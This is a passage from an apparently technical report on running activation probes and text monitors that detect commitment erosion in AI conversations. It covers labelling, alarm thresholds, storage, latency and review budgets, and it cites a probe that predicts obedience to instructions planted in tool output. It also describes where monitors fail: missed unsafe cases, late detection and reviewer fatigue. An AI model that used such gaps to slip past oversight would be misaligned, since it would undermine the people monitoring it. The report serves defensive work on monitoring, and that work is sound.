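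Companies that run open models can read the models' activations only if their serving software supports it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes reading and changing activations during a run as a new requirement for these systems. The SingProbe team has released versions of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that score tokens as the model writes. It also trained separate probes for 29 open models. None of these probes detects erosion, but a builder could reuse the software with different probe weights.

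### Labels and thresholds

A 100-turn conversation of 50,000 tokens contains about 37,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs two and a half hours to read it once, so labelling 300 such conversations would take 750 hours. McKenzie and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, which labelled each of their evaluation datasets within minutes. They spent only about $7,000 on computation for the whole project, including failed experiments. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would run significantly improved the probe.

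Automated labels worked there partly because high stakes are usually apparent from the text. Erosion is harder to label, and the automated judge in Kruthof's study missed many cases of it. A builder can save human effort by having people read only the turns that two language models label differently, plus a random sample of the rest.

Labels that mark when erosion starts take more compute to produce. The SingProbe report describes how another team labelled individual tokens by having a model continue the text several times from each point and counting how many continuations became unsafe. A builder could label erosion the same way by continuing a conversation ten times from each of its 100 turns. At 500 tokens per continuation, this would generate 500,000 tokens, ten times the length of the original. The SingProbe team avoided this by giving each reply a single label and training the probe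 mostly on the tokens it already scored as risky. The same approach might work for erosion with one label per conversation, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Setting the alarm threshold also requires harmless examples. By the $3/n$ rule from the held-out tests, a false positive limit of 0.1% requires at least about 3,000 independent harmless conversations.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a threshold can fail badly even when the probe has a good AUROC. One probe predicted whether an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task and counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered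 one, so the rate per attempt would be lower. If an operator hired reviewers based on the intended rate, an error of this size would double their workload.

None of this is a one-off expense, because fine-tuning the model can make a probe unreliable and force the builder to refit it.

### Storage, privacy and delay

Activations take up much more space than text. At two bytes per number, one layer of a model with width 8,192 produces about 16 kilobytes per token. A service with 10 million turns a day of 500 tokens each would produce about 82 terabytes a day from that layer alone. Saving every layer takes even more space. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), 96 tokens from a small model with 32 layers took up 24 megabytes.

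A monitor in use can compute each reading, keep that one number and discard the activations. For the same service, the readings take up about 40 megabytes a day. Storage matters mainly during development. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of data and activations for less than $10 a month. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer, because this makes it faster to try new designs. For probes that read many layers, it may be cheaper to keep the text and recompute the activations.

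Stored activations need the same protection as the conversations they come from. Probes can detect personal information in the activations, so deleting names from the transcript doesn't make them anonymous. Probe readings reveal less, but a reviewer who investigates an alarm still needs the transcript.

A probe adds little delay because it can score each token while the model writes the next one. An attention probe might seem slower, since its weights depend on every token so far. Kramár and colleagues show that it can also update its reading one token at a time. In the notation used earlier for attention pooling, the software keeps two running totals:

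$$N_t=N_{t-1}+e^{q\cdot h_t}(v\cdot h_t),\qquad D_t=D_{t-1}+e^{q\cdot h_t},\qquad r_t=\frac{N_t}{D_t}.$$

The second stage of a cascade is slower, but it runs only on escalated cases. An agent's operator could allow harmless steps, such as reading a file, during this check and delay payments, emails and deletions until it finishes.

### A review budget

People are the most expensive stage. Suppose a service handles 10 million turns a day and its monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of them:

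$$10{,}000{,}000\times0.001=10{,}000\text{ alarms a day}.$$

Reviewing 10,000 alarms at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or 104 people working an eight-hour day. Five minutes is enough only if the software shows the reviewer the rule and the turns where the probe's reading changed. Going through the whole conversation would take hours per alarm.

If a commitment erodes in 100 of those turns and the monitor catches 60, only one alarm in 167 is correct. Reviewers who see so few real cases may start dismissing alarms out of habit.

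A second automated stage would leave far fewer alarms for people to review. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms, roughly as the second stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ did for misuse, and confirms 90% of the true ones. About 99 false and 54 true alarms would remain, which two people could review in a day. The second stage would have to read 10,000 histories of 25,000 tokens each, or 5% of the day's tokens. With an 8B classifier, that adds only about 0.6% to the computation of a 70B model. The 99% and 90% rates are assumptions that still need to be tested on erosion.

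An operator can also set the alarm rate by how many reviews its staff can handle. If they can review 200 alarms a day and there is no second stage, the rate has to stay below 0.002% of turns, and few probes have been tested at such a low rate. Staff can also review all alarms from one conversation together. If a flagged conversation typically produces ten alarms, 10,000 alarms become 1,000 reviews.

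Part of the review budget should go to conversations that raised no alarm, because reviewing only alarms reveals false positives but not missed failures. A small random sample of these conversations can show whether the monitor misses common failures, though not rare ones. If one in a thousand contains a missed failure, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 to find one.

### Every token, every turn or only some turns

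Reading every token makes sense when the operator controls the model and wants to be able to stop a reply partway through. It is also useful for detecting breaches that take only a few words, such as one wrong argument in a function call. The added computation is negligible, but each token read is another chance of a false alarm, and the threshold has to account for that.

One reading per turn is a better default for slow erosion. The software can take it just before each reply or action, while there is still time to intervene. A single reading keeps storage small and provides one value per turn to add to a cumulative sum.

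Reading only some turns is worthwhile when each reading takes extra computation, as with a large text monitor or a test question asked in a copy of the conversation. Without a cache, a text monitor that rereads the history every tenth turn processes 275,000 tokens over 100 turns, compared with 2.5 million if it runs every turn. However, it can detect drift up to nine turns late, which would be too slow for early drift like that in Kruthof's study.

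The operator can also easily improve on a fixed interval by running the compute-heavy check after each compaction and before any action that can't be undone. A probe that takes little compute can run on every turn and trigger further checks in between.
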